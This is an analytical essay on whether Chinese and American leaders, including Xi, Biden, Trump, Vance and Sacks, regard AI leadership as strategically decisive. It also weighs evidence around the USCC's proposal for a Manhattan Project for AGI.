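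Xi uses the expression much more broadly. On 30 January 2026 he held a Politburo session on "future industries" and said that developing them was important for seizing the commanding heights of science, technology and industry. CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), a translation from a Washington research centre, translates the same word as "high ground". In the full speech, *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (Xi, 2026), he names the fields that should get the most attention by 2030: quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, sixth-generation mobile networks and embodied intelligence, which means AI in robots and other machines. Xi may have left out other kinds of AI because they are no longer industries of the future. Even so, he used the language of commanding heights for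 a group of technologies in which AI had only a small part.

The same is true of the "new whole-of-nation system", a slogan for concentrating the country's resources on a technological goal. Xi applied it to AI in April 2025 and to future industries in general nine months later. In another text, which appears in Tracking People's Daily's *Xi's 6-Point Agenda for China's Science & Technology Advancement*, he lists AI, quantum technology and the life sciences as "frontier" fields, chips and advanced manufacturing as "key" fields, and the deep sea, deep space and the deep earth as "strategic" fields.

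The Politburo often holds study sessions on technology, so a session on AI doesn't by itself show that its members consider AI strategically decisive. *Politburo gets marching orders for building "future industries"* (2026), by the consultancy Trivium China, found that the current Politburo had given about a quarter of its sessions to technology, up from around 15% between 2018 and 2023. That would be about six of the first 24, including the April 2025 session on AI. In 2019 the Politburo studied blockchain, the record-keeping technology behind Bitcoin, and the industry ministry quoted that session in a policy document two years later, according to ChinaTalk. Few people would infer from this that Xi expected blockchain to decide which country was the most powerful.

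Chinese officials still take these slogans seriously, because they show where money and promotion are likely to be. As evidence of Xi's beliefs, the slogans are good evidence for the weak claim, but they can't show that he thinks AI is different in kind from quantum computing or fusion, because he would use them whether or not he did.

### "Epoch-making" AI and the Five-Year Plan

One reported remark by Xi did seem to set AI apart. On 20 January 2026, he told senior officials at the Central Party School that AI was an "epoch-making technological transformation", according to Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI 'epoch-making' as China's focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026), which relied on the *South China Morning Post*. He reportedly compared AI to the Industrial Revolution and the early internet, though he also named quantum computing and biotechnology as leading frontier technologies.

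The remark is hard to find in the official record. At the end of April, the party's theory journal *Qiushi* published a text of the speech that does not include the phrase "epoch-making" and names AI only once. In it, Xi says that a technological revolution typified by AI is changing how people produce, live, learn and work, and is also bringing hidden dangers. This is one of his two examples of changing situations that officials need to follow closely, the other being China's shrinking and ageing population. In the corresponding passage of state television's same-day summary, translated in Sinocism's *Xi Jinping Delivered an Important Speech at the Opening Ceremony* (2026), he refers to the technological revolution without naming AI.

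*Qiushi*'s editors may have cut the phrase, or the press may have attached words from another occasion to this speech. Even if the speech included the phrase, it would not establish which of the three claims the speaker holds, because someone can hold any of them and call AI epoch-making. Electricity was epoch-making too, and no country gained lasting dominance by being first to use it.

Xi spoke mainly that day about the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. The party's recommendations for the plan are unusually good evidence of what the leaders had agreed on, because they drafted the document themselves. In his explanation of the recommendations, Xi says he headed the drafting group, with Li Qiang, Wang Huning, Cai Qi and Ding Xuexiang as his deputies. All five sit on the Politburo Standing Committee, China's top decision-making body.

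These men put a modern industrial system first among the plan's strategic tasks, and Xi told the Party School that they had considered this choice carefully. He called advanced manufacturing the backbone of that system. Trivium China's *Xi wants top officials focused on manufacturing* (2026) concluded that better manufacturing was the overarching goal of the whole plan. AI is important to this goal because Xi wants industry to become more "intelligent", but he presents it as a way to strengthen China's existing economy. Premier Li Qiang took a similar position three weeks later, when the State Council held its own study session on AI. Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for comprehensive push in AI innovation, application* (2026) reported that he wanted innovation, industrial growth and application to advance together.

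Xi also told the officials not to rush into new technologies all at once, and not to throw away China's strengths in traditional industries. Ten days later he warned local governments against "burning money" on fashionable projects. These warnings count against the strong claim, but only mildly. One would not expect them from a leader who thought that whoever finished first would dominate for good. But Xi was complaining about provinces copying one another, and a leader who wanted a national sprint to AGI would also want to stop them from wasting money and chips.

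### Is AGI central to Beijing's strategy?

Specialists have drawn opposite conclusions from this same small set of texts. Johnson argues that AGI has become a top priority of the party's technology planning. He accepts that Beijing wants AI in factories, hospitals and government offices, but thinks this serves the same strategy. In his view, widespread use brings growth and political legitimacy, while breakthroughs at the frontier let China control general intelligence without depending on foreigners. If he is right, counting Xi's many references to manufacturing and other applications proves little, because a leader who wanted AGI would also talk about them.

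Johnson's evidence that the top leaders want AGI is weaker. He traces the goal through four policies. The 2017 plan calls for research on "general" AI models, but the Chinese word, 通用, is ambiguous. A 2023 Beijing policy on "new paths toward AGI" and a similar Shanghai programme of April 2025 came from city governments, and Xi has complained repeatedly that local governments follow trends blindly. The last is the State Council's AI Plus policy of August 2025, which sets milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Johnson points to its inclusion of AI agents and foundation models, which he calls "AGI-adjacent". He also concedes that Xi did not use the term AGI in his 2018 speech, though he thinks the speech presupposed the ambition.

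The boldest statement Johnson quotes is from Wu Yongming, the head of Alibaba, who has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Johnson takes this as a sign of how the party-state now thinks. But Wu runs a company that sells AI and needs investors to believe in it, and he wasn't necessarily speaking for Xi.

The Believer in ChinaTalk cites stronger evidence from Gao Wen, the computer scientist who lectured the Politburo in 2018. In February 2025, Gao wrote in *People's Daily* that AI was moving from "weak AI" to "strong AI", a common name for something like AGI. He also called AI the "strategic commanding height in great power competition". China's leaders have listened to Gao, and the party's main newspaper printed his view, so they have heard the argument and evidently do not consider it too extreme to publish.

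But Gao is an adviser. He sat on the committee of experts that the government formed in 2018 to help carry out its AI plan, and he heads Pengcheng Laboratory, a research institute that stands to gain if leaders take AI more seriously. He lectured the Politburo more than six years before he wrote the article, and when its members next studied AI, two months after the article appeared, they listened to somebody else. His wording is also compatible with the middle claim, because an army on the commanding heights has a great advantage but can still lose them.

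The other side cites more direct evidence from the leaders' own statements. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute argues in *China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart, 2025) that the April 2025 session was about adoption, and he notes that state television's headline mentioned an application-oriented approach. In ChinaTalk, the Skeptic quotes Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier who leads the party's science and technology commission, as promising that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition". The Believer dismisses this remark as diplomacy, which is reasonable because a government racing to AGI would not want to alarm the Americans.

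Another of the Skeptic's examples is harder to explain in this way. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, says openly that his company aims to build AGI. In early 2025 he met Xi and Premier Li Qiang, and he reportedly discussed with Li that year's Government Work Report, which sets out the government's priorities. The finished report promoted the wide use of large AI models, along with AI-enabled phones and computers. If Liang asked for a national push towards AGI, Li did not publicly take up the idea.

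Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and the independent researcher Kristy Loke make the broadest version of the case in The Wire China, arguing that China is not racing to AGI. They say most of its influential policy advisers see current methods as promising but probably not sufficient for reaching AGI. China's top leaders have not made AGI a national priority or target, and it is unclear whether they want it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke want the United States to cooperate with China on AI risks, and their reading of Beijing supports that position, just as Johnson's supports competing harder.

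These sceptical accounts overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Loke had already made the argument about adoption in DigiChina's *Forum* on the April 2025 session, and Rinehart relies partly on an earlier ChinaTalk article about China's 2024 legislative meetings, where most delegates reportedly saw AGI as a distant goal. Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute took a middle position in that *Forum*. She thought Chinese policymakers tacitly supported AGI, provided it was economically useful and had basic safety mechanisms.

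ChinaTalk sides with the Skeptic because it finds no clear evidence that senior policymakers expect AGI soon. This conclusion is narrower than it may appear, since ChinaTalk counts people as believers only if they think AGI is likely within years rather than decades. Xi could believe the strong claim but expect AGI to be decades away, and his speeches might look much as they do today.

Even if Johnson is right, the strong claim does not follow. A government can want AGI because it would make workers more productive and armies more effective, and still expect other countries to build it soon afterwards. Johnson describes AGI as a tool of modernisation and a lever of international power, but neither description implies that the first country to have it could keep everyone else down.

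At a Washington event that Rinehart reported on, Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University raised a difficulty for the strong claim. He imagined being Xi and listening to American laboratories predict how AI would transform the economy. He said that he would find even a tenuous American lead "nearly intolerable", and asked why the situation was not already more unstable. Rinehart answers that Chinese policymakers care more about near-term adoption. Another possibility is that they take the laboratories seriously but think China can catch up.

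### Xi in Shanghai

Xi gave his most public account of AI on 17 July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In the official English version, *Full text* (Xi, 2026), he compares AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet. He calls it "a new engine of world economic growth" and wants it to be "a trusted tool for humanity" that always remains under human control. He says AI development should be a symphony of international cooperation and not "a solo performance by a single country".

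Taken literally, this is far from the strong claim, because a tool that drives growth everywhere would not let its first owner rule the rest. But Xi was speaking to foreign governments, many of them in developing countries, and he had things to offer them. He announced 5,000 places on AI training and seminar programmes and celebrated the founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on the conference, saw the new body as a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance and to draw developing countries towards Chinese technology. A leader making such offers would not tell his guests that he hoped to dominate them, so the line about a solo performance is weak evidence of what he believes.

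Xi's tone on competition changes with the audience. With his own officials he talks about seizing the initiative and gaining an advantage, and with foreign audiences, as in the Shanghai speech, about sharing. But he tells both groups that AI will drive economic growth and transform industry, as he has said since 2018. In Shanghai he valued China's "core smart economy industries" at 1 trillion yuan or more, the figure that the 2017 plan had set for the core AI industry in 2030, although the two categories may not match exactly. Xi probably believes that AI matters a great deal to the economy, but his statements about rivalry to either audience are harder to take at face value.

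The Chinese text of the speech also includes the word 失控, or "loss of control", which has no direct counterpart in the official English version. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Arcesati calls this Xi's first known reference to loss of control as a risk of AI in particular. In January, Xi had told the Politburo to prepare for 技术失控, or technology getting out of control, but in the Chinese text of that speech he was discussing future industries as a whole, and he listed this danger with ethical lapses and the misuse of data.

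Specialists disagree about how much the new word means. Arcesati thinks Xi probably had in mind AI systems that malfunction or misbehave. She sees a further hint in his distinction between "inherent and secondary risks", since inherent risks could include flaws in a model's design. But she finds it unclear whether China's leaders worry, as safety researchers abroad do, about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Chinese officials have long called for "controllable" AI, sometimes meaning political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. An essay published in the party's top theory journal the day before Xi spoke suggested a different concern, preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI.

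Writing in the same *Forum*, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group saw a "subtle but meaningful" shift in how Chinese leaders talk about AI safety. In the past, they tended to leave it until the end of a speech or mention it in passing. Xi gave it a prominent place in Shanghai, and he had spent more time on it at a science conference a few days earlier. Lu connects the change to the progress of Chinese models, because officials could treat the dangers of the most advanced systems as someone else's problem when Chinese models lagged. She leaves open whether the shift is strategic or merely opportunistic, since a country that wants to lead on AI governance has to show that it shares other countries' worries.

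Some of Xi's language on risk is also standard wording. He called for technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI in April 2025, for all future industries in January 2026, and for AI again in July. The references to loss of control and inherent risks are better evidence of new thinking, because neither is part of that standard wording.

The Believer in ChinaTalk argues that nobody would worry about existential risk from AI without first believing that AI could be transformative. By that reasoning, Xi's new vocabulary could be a sign that he takes very powerful AI seriously. But a leader can fear that an AI agent will get out of control in a bank or a power grid without expecting superintelligence. And even if Xi does fear losing control of superintelligence, that would not mean that he believes the strong claim.

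## What American leaders have said

American leaders speak about AI more often than Chinese leaders do and with less preparation, including in radio interviews, on podcasts and, in Donald Trump's case, at a golf tournament. They also use bolder language. But most of them were seeking something when they spoke, such as money from Congress, fewer rules or room for data centres, and they have not agreed on what the United States would gain from leading in AI.

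### Sullivan and the Biden memorandum

On 16 September 2022, Joe Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, spoke at a summit of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington research organisation. He said the United States used to aim to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022).

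Sullivan was talking about "foundational" technologies, and his examples were advanced logic and memory chips, though out of context this sounds like preparation for a race with one winner. He mentioned AI elsewhere, as part of one of three families of technology that he expected to matter most in the next decade: computing (chips, quantum systems and AI), biotechnology and clean energy. He called leadership in each a national security imperative. He therefore made only the weak claim about AI itself. His position on chips amounts to the middle claim, since a government that tries to keep the largest lead it can must expect its rival to keep trying to catch up.

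Sullivan was arguing for specific policies. He said that restrictions on Russia had forced it to use dishwasher chips in military equipment, and that export controls could become a "strategic asset". Three weeks later, the administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China. He also wanted Congress to fund research that it had so far only authorised. An adviser with these aims would have stressed the importance of chips whether he expected them to bring a useful advantage or a permanent one.

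In the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), issued in October, Biden called AI "an era-defining technology" and warned that giving up the American edge would greatly harm national security. Sullivan presented the memorandum at the National Defense University, where he said that the application of AI "will define the future" (*Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, 2024). The White House's fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), used milder language, stating that the memorandum was based on the premise that advances in AI were expected to have "significant implications" for national security and foreign policy soon.

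This is the middle claim. Biden writes that the United States has had a head start, but that competitors are working hard to catch up and may soon spend more than American developers can match without government help. He uses the word "decisive" only for the past, writing that American institutions gained "a decisive edge" by pioneering radar, the Global Positioning System and nuclear propulsion, all of which rivals now have. He also says that success will depend partly on American leadership in developing global norms for AI, which would be an odd measure if he expected the first country to reach superintelligence to dictate terms to the rest.

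Biden addressed the memorandum to the heads of government agencies. He wanted them to adopt AI faster and more safely, and a warning about losing ground to competitors is a good way to hurry them. He also attached a classified annex, so the public text may leave out some of what his officials thought.

Since leaving office, Sullivan has described the strong claim as one scenario among several. In PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China*, he describes a possible world in which superintelligence is close, AI improves itself, and the first country to get there gains an enduring advantage that others find hard to overcome. Even in that world, he says, the winner would not quite take all, but would take "a heck of a lot". He says many people, including the heads of major American AI companies, believe we are living in it. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said that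 intense but carefully managed competition with China could continue even after very powerful AI arrives.

These remarks are somewhat better evidence of what Sullivan believes than his speeches, because he no longer had a budget to defend when he made them. But managed competition was his own policy, and he would want it to last. He seems to take the strong claim seriously without having accepted it, though this is his view in hindsight and may not be what he thought in 2022.

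### Vance on muskets and masters

JD Vance, Trump's vice president, has come closer to the strong claim. He told the conservative radio host Glenn Beck in an interview that if China caught up, the United States "may never, ever have an edge" over it in AI again, according to Blaze Media's *'Full pedal to the metal'*. He estimated the American lead at 12 months, maybe two years, and added that six months is a lifetime in AI.

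Taken literally, this is a claim that only a Chinese lead might be permanent. Vance thought that China could wipe out an American lead of a year or two, but he feared that the United States might never recover from losing it. Blaze Media's account does not explain why a Chinese lead would last when an American one would not. When Vance explained why the lead mattered, he talked about weapons. He wanted to avoid a war in which Americans had muskets and the Chinese had M-16 rifles, and he worried about AI making Chinese missiles more accurate. A country with muskets would lose badly, but it could still buy or build rifles, so this part of the interview supports only the middle claim.

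Vance made his best-known remark on AI in May 2025, in Rome, where the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed him for a podcast. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, and he brought up "the arms race component" himself. According to the automatic transcript in Metacast's *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, Vance answered that he did not know. If the United States paused and China did not, he said, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI". (The PRC is the People's Republic of China.)

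Vance's remark about being enslaved by a rival's AI sounds like the strong claim, and he had certainly read the argument for it. He told Douthat that he had read the paper by the podcast's previous guest, Daniel Kokotajlo. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo wrote with colleagues, is a scenario in which the United States and China race to build superintelligence.

But three months earlier, Vance had used the same image for something more ordinary, buying technology from a country like China. At an AI summit in Paris, he warned other governments that partnering with authoritarian regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master" that would seize their information infrastructure, as VOA (2025) reported. By "PRC-mediated AI" he may have meant a world that depends on Chinese systems, which would be unpleasant, but a country could end its dependence.

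The rest of the Rome interview makes it harder to argue that Vance expects superintelligence to give one country lasting dominance, because the economic changes he predicted were modest. He told Douthat that he expected AI to change the economy fairly slowly, and he compared it to the cash machine, which did not put bank tellers out of work. He also predicted that truck drivers would get a little more sleep. His main worries were teenagers who prefer chatbots to people, the collapse of cybersecurity and attacks on communications in space.

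Vance's answer about pausing is also less firm than it looks. A leader sure of the strong claim should have ruled out pausing alone, since it would mean handing China permanent control. Vance said he didn't know, and he objected only to a pause that China did not join. He added that the American government was not equipped to provide full moral leadership on AI and that he hoped the Pope would. The administration's policy did not require him to admit this, so his answer probably reflects real uncertainty.

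### "Dominance" in official plans

The White House published the administration's main statement on AI, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, on 23 July 2025. Three officials signed the introduction: Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser; David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, secretary of state and acting national security adviser. They wrote that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would "set global AI standards and reap broad economic and military benefits". They also wrote that winning would bring a "golden age" for Americans, with new materials, drugs and sources of energy, and compared this to an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once.

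These benefits are very large, but none of them requires the loser to stay behind permanently, so this is the middle claim. The three officials also make the middle claim in the plan when they urge America to win this race as it won the space race. The United States beat the Soviet Union to the Moon, but the Soviet Union kept its satellites and missiles and remained a superpower for another two decades.

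Trump makes the boldest statement in a quotation at the front of the plan, where he calls it a national security imperative to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Unchallenged dominance is close to the strong claim. But he was writing about several "transformative technologies", with AI as his example, and the word "maintain" implies that the dominance could be lost.

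The plan also names slow adoption as the bottleneck to AI's full benefits, especially in large organisations and in sectors such as healthcare. This is close to Jeffrey Ding's argument that countries gain most by spreading a technology through their economies. A government that expected everything to depend on who built the first superintelligence would probably have worried more about AI laboratories than about adoption.

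The idea of an AI race helped the administration argue for lighter regulation. The first set of policies in its AI plan concerns "red tape", and the plan proposes steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI laws. The administration presented the plan at a live podcast event called "Winning the AI Race" (Fortune, 2025). The hosts were *All-In*, which Sacks co-hosts with other investors, and a coalition of legislators and technology investors, and much of the audience therefore stood to profit from lighter rules. Trump promised there that America, having started the AI race, was "going to win it", according to the White House's *President Trump at AI Summit*.

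The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025), published a few months later, lists five core foreign policy interests. The last is that American technology and standards, particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, should "drive the world forward". The others concern the Western Hemisphere, trade and sea lanes in Asia, the security of Europe, and the Middle East. The strategy describes border security as the primary element of national security and calls for industrial strength to be the highest priority of economic policy. It therefore treats AI leadership as one important goal among several.

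The strategy also rejects "the ill-fated concept of global domination" for the United States and calls the pursuit of permanent American domination undesirable and impossible. This language is about foreign wars and international institutions, and probably wasn't written with superintelligence in mind. Still, somebody who thought that AI would soon make permanent domination possible might have hesitated to sign that statement. Many people work on a strategy like this one, so it is better evidence of what the administration could agree on than of what Trump believes.

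The official wording closest to the strong claim, that an AI advantage would be both decisive and lasting, came in June 2026. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced Biden's memorandum, Trump promises to secure "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries".

The orders that follow are much more modest. Trump tells the armed forces and intelligence agencies to buy AI from several suppliers, speed up procurement, train staff, review their guidance every year, and close the gap between the AI models that the public can use and those available to national security staff. A government trying to seize permanent dominance would aim for more than catching up with publicly available models. So although "enduring" suggests the strong claim, it probably describes a lead that the United States would have to keep renewing,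 which is the middle claim.

In August 2026, after publishing its security strategy, the administration released a strategy for science and technology that Congress requires. *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (Willrich, 2026) notes that the new strategy stresses leadership in emerging technologies generally and warns of losing the advantage to China. That warning, too, is compatible with AI being one priority among several.

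### "Whoever wins AI wins"

Trump's own remarks are shorter and harder to classify. In a CNBC interview at the start of July 2026, he said that AI was "much bigger than the internet" and that "whoever's number one is going to really win the race". IANS's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026) paraphrased this as saying the leader would gain a decisive global advantage, but Trump did not say that. His sentence is nearly true by definition, since whoever is number one at the end of a race has won it. The comparison with the internet suggests the middle claim at most, since the United States led in building the internet and grew rich from it, but China also built large internet companies.

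Trump took credit for America's position in AI, telling CNBC that the country was "substantially number one" and would have been in last place without his decision to let AI companies build their own power plants. He said that AI needed some guard rails, but as few as possible.

On 13 September 2026, a reporter asked Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. The day before, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for a slowdown so that safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had agreed. According to the AP report in AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), Trump answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He repeated the line to reporters on the flight home.

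This statement is stronger than the one in July because the second "wins" is unqualified. Taken literally, it makes the strong claim that AI decides the whole contest between the two countries. But it is a four-word slogan in answer to a question about regulation, and it served to reject slowing down without discussing it.

His comments about AI's dangers make it less likely that he meant the strong claim. He blamed "negative forces" for raising things "that won't happen". He did not say which things, and later that day he denied downplaying the risks and said AI would do far more good than harm. But the case for lasting dominance depends on AI becoming powerful enough to disarm a nuclear rival, which would obviously make it dangerous. Someone confident of controlling superintelligence could expect that dominance and still dismiss the danger, but people more often dismiss it because they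 expect AI to be only a very profitable technology.

Other cabinet members have used the same language with no more detail. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* played two clips in June 2026. In one, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls the United States an "AI superpower", says that China is trailing substantially, and wants to keep the American lead. In the other, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says that the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Neither man explains in these clips what losing would mean.

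### What counts as winning

Two of Trump's advisers have been more specific. Sacks said in 2025 that if American technology made up, say, 80 percent of global compute in five years, that would be winning, according to MeriTalk's *Sacks lays out how US can win AI race, warns of repercussions*. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, told an Axios event in September 2025 that "the metric is market share". In Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025), he says he means the whole "stack" of chips, models and applications, and wants most of the world to use the American one. He suggests counting tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, to see whose models people are using. Axios noted that this would be hard, particularly for Chinese technology.

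Market share fits the middle claim. A company with 80 percent of a market makes a lot of money and sets the standards, but its customers can leave. If the first superintelligence would settle which country ruled the rest, it would hardly matter whose chips were running in Brazil or Indonesia a year earlier. Sacks could answer that chip sales pay for the research that leads to superintelligence. He might be right, but market share would then be a means of winning rather than the definition of it.

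Defining success as market share also suited Sacks's case against a Biden rule that limited how many American chips other countries could buy, because it gave the government a reason to sell more of them. Krishnan used the same reasoning to defend some chip sales to China, arguing that they take revenue from Chinese firms such as Huawei. At the same event, Amodei objected that American chips help China build better models, which then compete with American ones. Sullivan had argued in 2022 for withholding chips to keep the lead. The belief that America must lead in AI evidently does not determine whether an official supports selling chips to China.

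Sacks and Krishnan are advisers, so their definition does not show what the president thinks. But Rubio said something close to their definition when the White House (2025) released the Action Plan. He called winning the AI race "non-negotiable" and said that America should set the technological standard so that the world "continues to run on American technology".

The competing definition, in which the winner is the first to reach AGI or superintelligence, is more common outside the government. Sullivan associates it with the heads of AI companies, and the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, drew on a similar idea when it proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI. None of the statements by Trump, Vance or Rubio described here defines winning that way. After leaving office, Sullivan complained in an essay for *Foreign Affairs* that Washington still needed "a clear definition of success"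 in its technological rivalry with China.

An official's use of the word "superintelligence" has become weak evidence of which view they hold. Since September 2026, the White House has used "super intelligence", or SI, as a name for AI in general. The White House's *Lead the World in SI* lists it with digital assets and advanced manufacturing among the technologies that Trump has promoted. An official who now promises to lead the world in superintelligence may mean only that American companies should sell good AI products, such as chatbots.

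Sacks has gone further and publicly doubted the strong claim. In August 2025 he wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong." Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reports that he thought the fear of one model dominating all the others now looked far-fetched, because several competing models performed well. Five major American companies were building models at the frontier, and none had left the others behind. If AI already improved itself fast enough to turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, we would expect one company to have pulled far ahead. He added that the race was dynamic and could change.

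Sacks's evidence was about companies, and it does not show that the United States could never pull away from China. The argument also suited his policy views, since he opposes most regulation of AI companies and the prospect of a runaway AI is one of the main reasons people give for such regulation. But by doubting the strong claim, he weakened his own side's best argument for urgency, which makes his remark a little more credible than another speech about winning the AI race.

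### Does the message change with the audience?

By 2026, officials had used the race with China to argue against federal and state rules and for new data centres and power plants. Trump's executive order of December 2025 said that global AI dominance required companies "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation", as quoted in Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026). Fox News' *Trump warns AI race is 'biggest thing' in hundreds of years* reported that he told American communities they must accept data centres to stay ahead of China.

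The president's argument that AI will decide the balance of power tells us little about whether he believes it. A president who believed it ought to oppose rules that slow AI down and explain why, and people usually argue for what they want with reasons they accept. But the argument is useful for opposing such rules, so a president who did not believe it would probably make it too.

Trump has told different audiences much the same thing about how much AI matters. They include investors on CNBC, reporters in Ireland and, in March 2026, a White House meeting about electricity bills. National Herald's *Donald Trump touts AI lead, hits China and Europe on energy* reports that at that meeting he treated AI as the key to military and economic supremacy. His memorandum to the armed forces and intelligence agencies uses even stronger language, though he did not need to persuade them about regulation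 or data centres. This consistency is some evidence that he sincerely thinks the stakes are high, but it would be stronger evidence if any of these audiences had given him a reason to say the opposite.

Officials have been less consistent about how far ahead the United States is. Trump says it leads "by a lot", according to PolitiFact's *Trump says the US leads China by a lot in AI*. Vance told Beck not to believe anyone who says America is way ahead. Timing may explain part of the difference, but each estimate also suited the speaker's purpose. Trump was claiming credit for the lead, while Vance was explaining why the country had to go "full pedal to the metal" and avoid European-style regulation.

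Sacks is the clearest example of a leader who kept the same conclusion when the facts changed. At Davos in January 2026, he said that the United States was still in the lead, with better models and chips, and he criticised state AI laws. In July 2026 a Chinese model, Kimi K3, beat leading American systems on several tests. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), Sacks warned that the country was in danger of losing the race, and he again argued for light regulation. He may well believe that regulation is harmful whether America is ahead or behind. If so, the race is not his main reason for opposing it, and his warnings about losing are weaker evidence that he believes AI leadership is strategically decisive.

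Vance's message varied more in emphasis than in substance. He warned foreign governments in Paris about depending on authoritarian technology, told Beck's conservative listeners about missiles, and talked to Douthat about lonely teenagers and the Pope. Each time, he presented AI in China's hands as a serious danger. He told only Douthat, who asked directly about losing control of AI, that he did not know whether the United States could stop developing it.

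Trump's support for data centres may be better evidence of his beliefs than any of these remarks. AP reported that by September 2026 politicians in both parties were distancing themselves from data centres because voters blamed the facilities for higher electricity bills and the loss of farmland and water. Trump kept supporting them through an election year. Somebody who thought AI was just one technology among many would have been more tempted to drop them. But Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) describes him as betting his presidency on AI and also describes his close alliance with technology billionaires, whose support and gifts he enjoys. A president could accept the political damage to please them or to keep the economy growing, and data centres would serve either purpose just as well if China caught up a year later.

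## The proposal for a Manhattan Project for AGI

A government that expected the first country with AGI to dominate all the others might try to build AGI itself, as the United States built the atomic bomb. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) urged Congress to do this. The commission does not speak for American leaders, so its proposal is weak evidence of what they believe. Their choices since then about what to build and what to leave to private companies are better evidence.

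### What the commission asked for

The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) calls on Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. This is the first of the report's 32 recommendations. The report defines AGI as systems that are at least as good as people "across all cognitive domains" and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

The commission wanted Congress to give the executive branch money, and the authority to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Congress usually funds programmes a year at a time, and a company has little reason to build a huge data centre for a customer that may have no budget next year. The commission also wanted Congress to have the secretary of defence give AI goods a "DX rating", the highest priority the Pentagon can attach to an order. Suppliers must fill DX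 orders first, so orders for chips and electrical equipment for AGI would come before those from commercial customers and most weapons programmes.

The recommendation did not specify a cost, a deadline or an agency to run the project. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed it, told Axios (2025) that the project would have to involve contracts with AI companies and that the commission had largely left the details to the executive branch.

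Kuiken made the strong claim at a hearing, saying that if China got to AGI first, the United States would find itself at "a perpetual strategic disadvantage" (The Washington Times, 2024). The text that all the commissioners agreed on is more cautious. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, the USCC chapter behind the recommendation, makes the middle claim that a country with a lead in key technologies will tip the balance of power in its favour and reap economic benefits far into the century. It makes this claim about AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries together.

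### Who the commissioners are

Congress created the USCC in 2000 to report on what trade with China means for national security. Party leaders in both chambers appoint its 12 members. In 2024 they included Aaron Friedberg, a political scientist at Princeton; Carte Goodwin, a former senator; Randall Schriver, a Pentagon official in Trump's first term; and Kuiken, a former Senate aide. Another member, Jacob Helberg, was advising the head of Palantir, which sells AI software to the American government and could expect to gain from a Manhattan Project for AGI.

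All 12 voted for the report, but it is a long document that also covers Chinese batteries, Taiwan and cheap online imports, so we can't tell from the vote how many of them had thought hard about AGI. The government does not have to act on their recommendations. Helberg, a supporter of the idea, later joined the Trump administration as an under secretary of state, but he was not among the people who make decisions with the president.

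### The evidence that China was racing

Helberg told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". The commission's chapter discusses Chinese AI at length but contains very little evidence about whether this is true. The commissioners cite the State Council's 2017 plan and a newer policy of applying AI across the economy. They judge that the United States leads in chips, computing power and models, and they quote the chairman of Alibaba, who said in April 2024 that Chinese companies were at least two years behind. They also report that Chinese ministries planned to raise the country's total computing power by about 50% between 2023 and 2025. That is a modest goal for a country racing to AGI, since leading AI developers were increasing the computing power used for their largest models several-fold each year.

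The military evidence is similar. Of almost 2,000 Chinese military contracts from part of 2020, 119 appeared to involve AI directly, and the largest group was for autonomous vehicles. China clearly wanted a strong AI industry and an army that used AI, but a government could want both without trying to build AGI.

The journalist Garrison Lovely made this criticism in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* on the day the report came out. He found only a handful of references to AGI in the report's 793 pages, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. He did not rule out that China was racing, but he asked why, if there was solid evidence for Helberg's statement, the commission had not published it.

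Lovely also found that the 2017 plan's target for the AI industry in 2030 was only slightly more optimistic than a current commercial forecast for the Chinese market. He took this as a sign of normal industrial ambition. The comparison is limited evidence of what the State Council believed in 2024, because it set the target five years before ChatGPT and its view of AI could have changed completely since then.

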